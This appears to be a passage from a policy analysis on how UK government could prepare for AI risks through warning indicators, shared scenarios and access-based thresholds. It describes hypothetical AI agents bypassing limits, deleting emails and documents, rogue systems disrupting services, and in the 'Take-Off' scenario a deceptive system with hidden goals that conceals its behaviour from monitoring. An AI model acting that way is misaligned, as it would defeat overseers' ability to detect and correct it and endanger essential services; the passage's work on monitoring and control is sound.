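On balance, a register entry for one bounded scenario would be worthwhile because it would help governments assign responsibility and test plans. The evidence is too weak for them to use the entry's position to decide whether AI matters more than floods or pandemics.

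### Indicators, futures and thresholds

The government could also prepare without estimating a likelihood, by monitoring warning signs such as how often agents bypass their limits, how long people take to notice, and how many agents can control essential services without approval. Each sign would need an agreed action. For example, if the median time to notice a bypass rose above an hour, operators might have to withdraw their agents' access to critical systems until monitoring improved. Stix and colleagues suggest that some deviations may be early warnings of worse events, so they are worth investigating even when the damage is small.

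A deceptive AI system could hide warning signs. In "Take-Off", the most extreme scenario from the Government Office for Science, the leading AI system has hidden goals and controls critical services. It conceals its behaviour so well that incidents look isolated and repairs seem to work. The number of known escapes might then fall even as the danger rose. Officials would also need measures that don't depend on detecting misbehaviour, such as how much access the system has.

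The same five futures give departments a common way to test their plans. Each combines six uncertainties, including how capable AI becomes, how secure it is and how much autonomy people give it. The futures have no likelihoods attached, and they assume the UK government does not intervene, so that departments can see what a policy would change. They include examples of all three grades. In "Slow Burn", agents unexpectedly delete emails or documents. In "Open Frontier", rogue systems disrupt services. The outlook to 2040 for "Take-Off" includes a possible existential threat.

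A hospital planner could check one plan against each future. Backups might be enough in "Slow Burn", but in "Open Frontier" the hospital would also need to work while disconnected from outside networks, perhaps for weeks. If the same investment would be needed in both futures, such as backups that no agent can alter, the planner can recommend it without deciding which future is likelier. The Government Office for Science wants departments to use the scenarios as a shared baseline, which would make them less likely to each imagine a different future. A department choosing between two expensive measures would still want a shared forecast, which the scenarios don't provide.

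The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee wants the government to define which harms are acceptable and where the limits of risk should be. It argues that the government, accountable to Parliament, must make these decisions with advice from researchers. A threshold would establish in advance when somebody has to act, which a register can leave unspecified even after describing a danger for years.

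A threshold would be much easier to enforce if it limited an AI system's access rather than its probability of causing harm. If a rule banned any system with more than a 1 in 10,000 annual chance of causing a bounded event, regulators would need an estimate that nobody can make reliably. A limit on access could instead bar AI agents from controlling a water company's pumps unless staff could disconnect the agent within ten minutes and run the pumps by hand, which an inspector could test in an afternoon.
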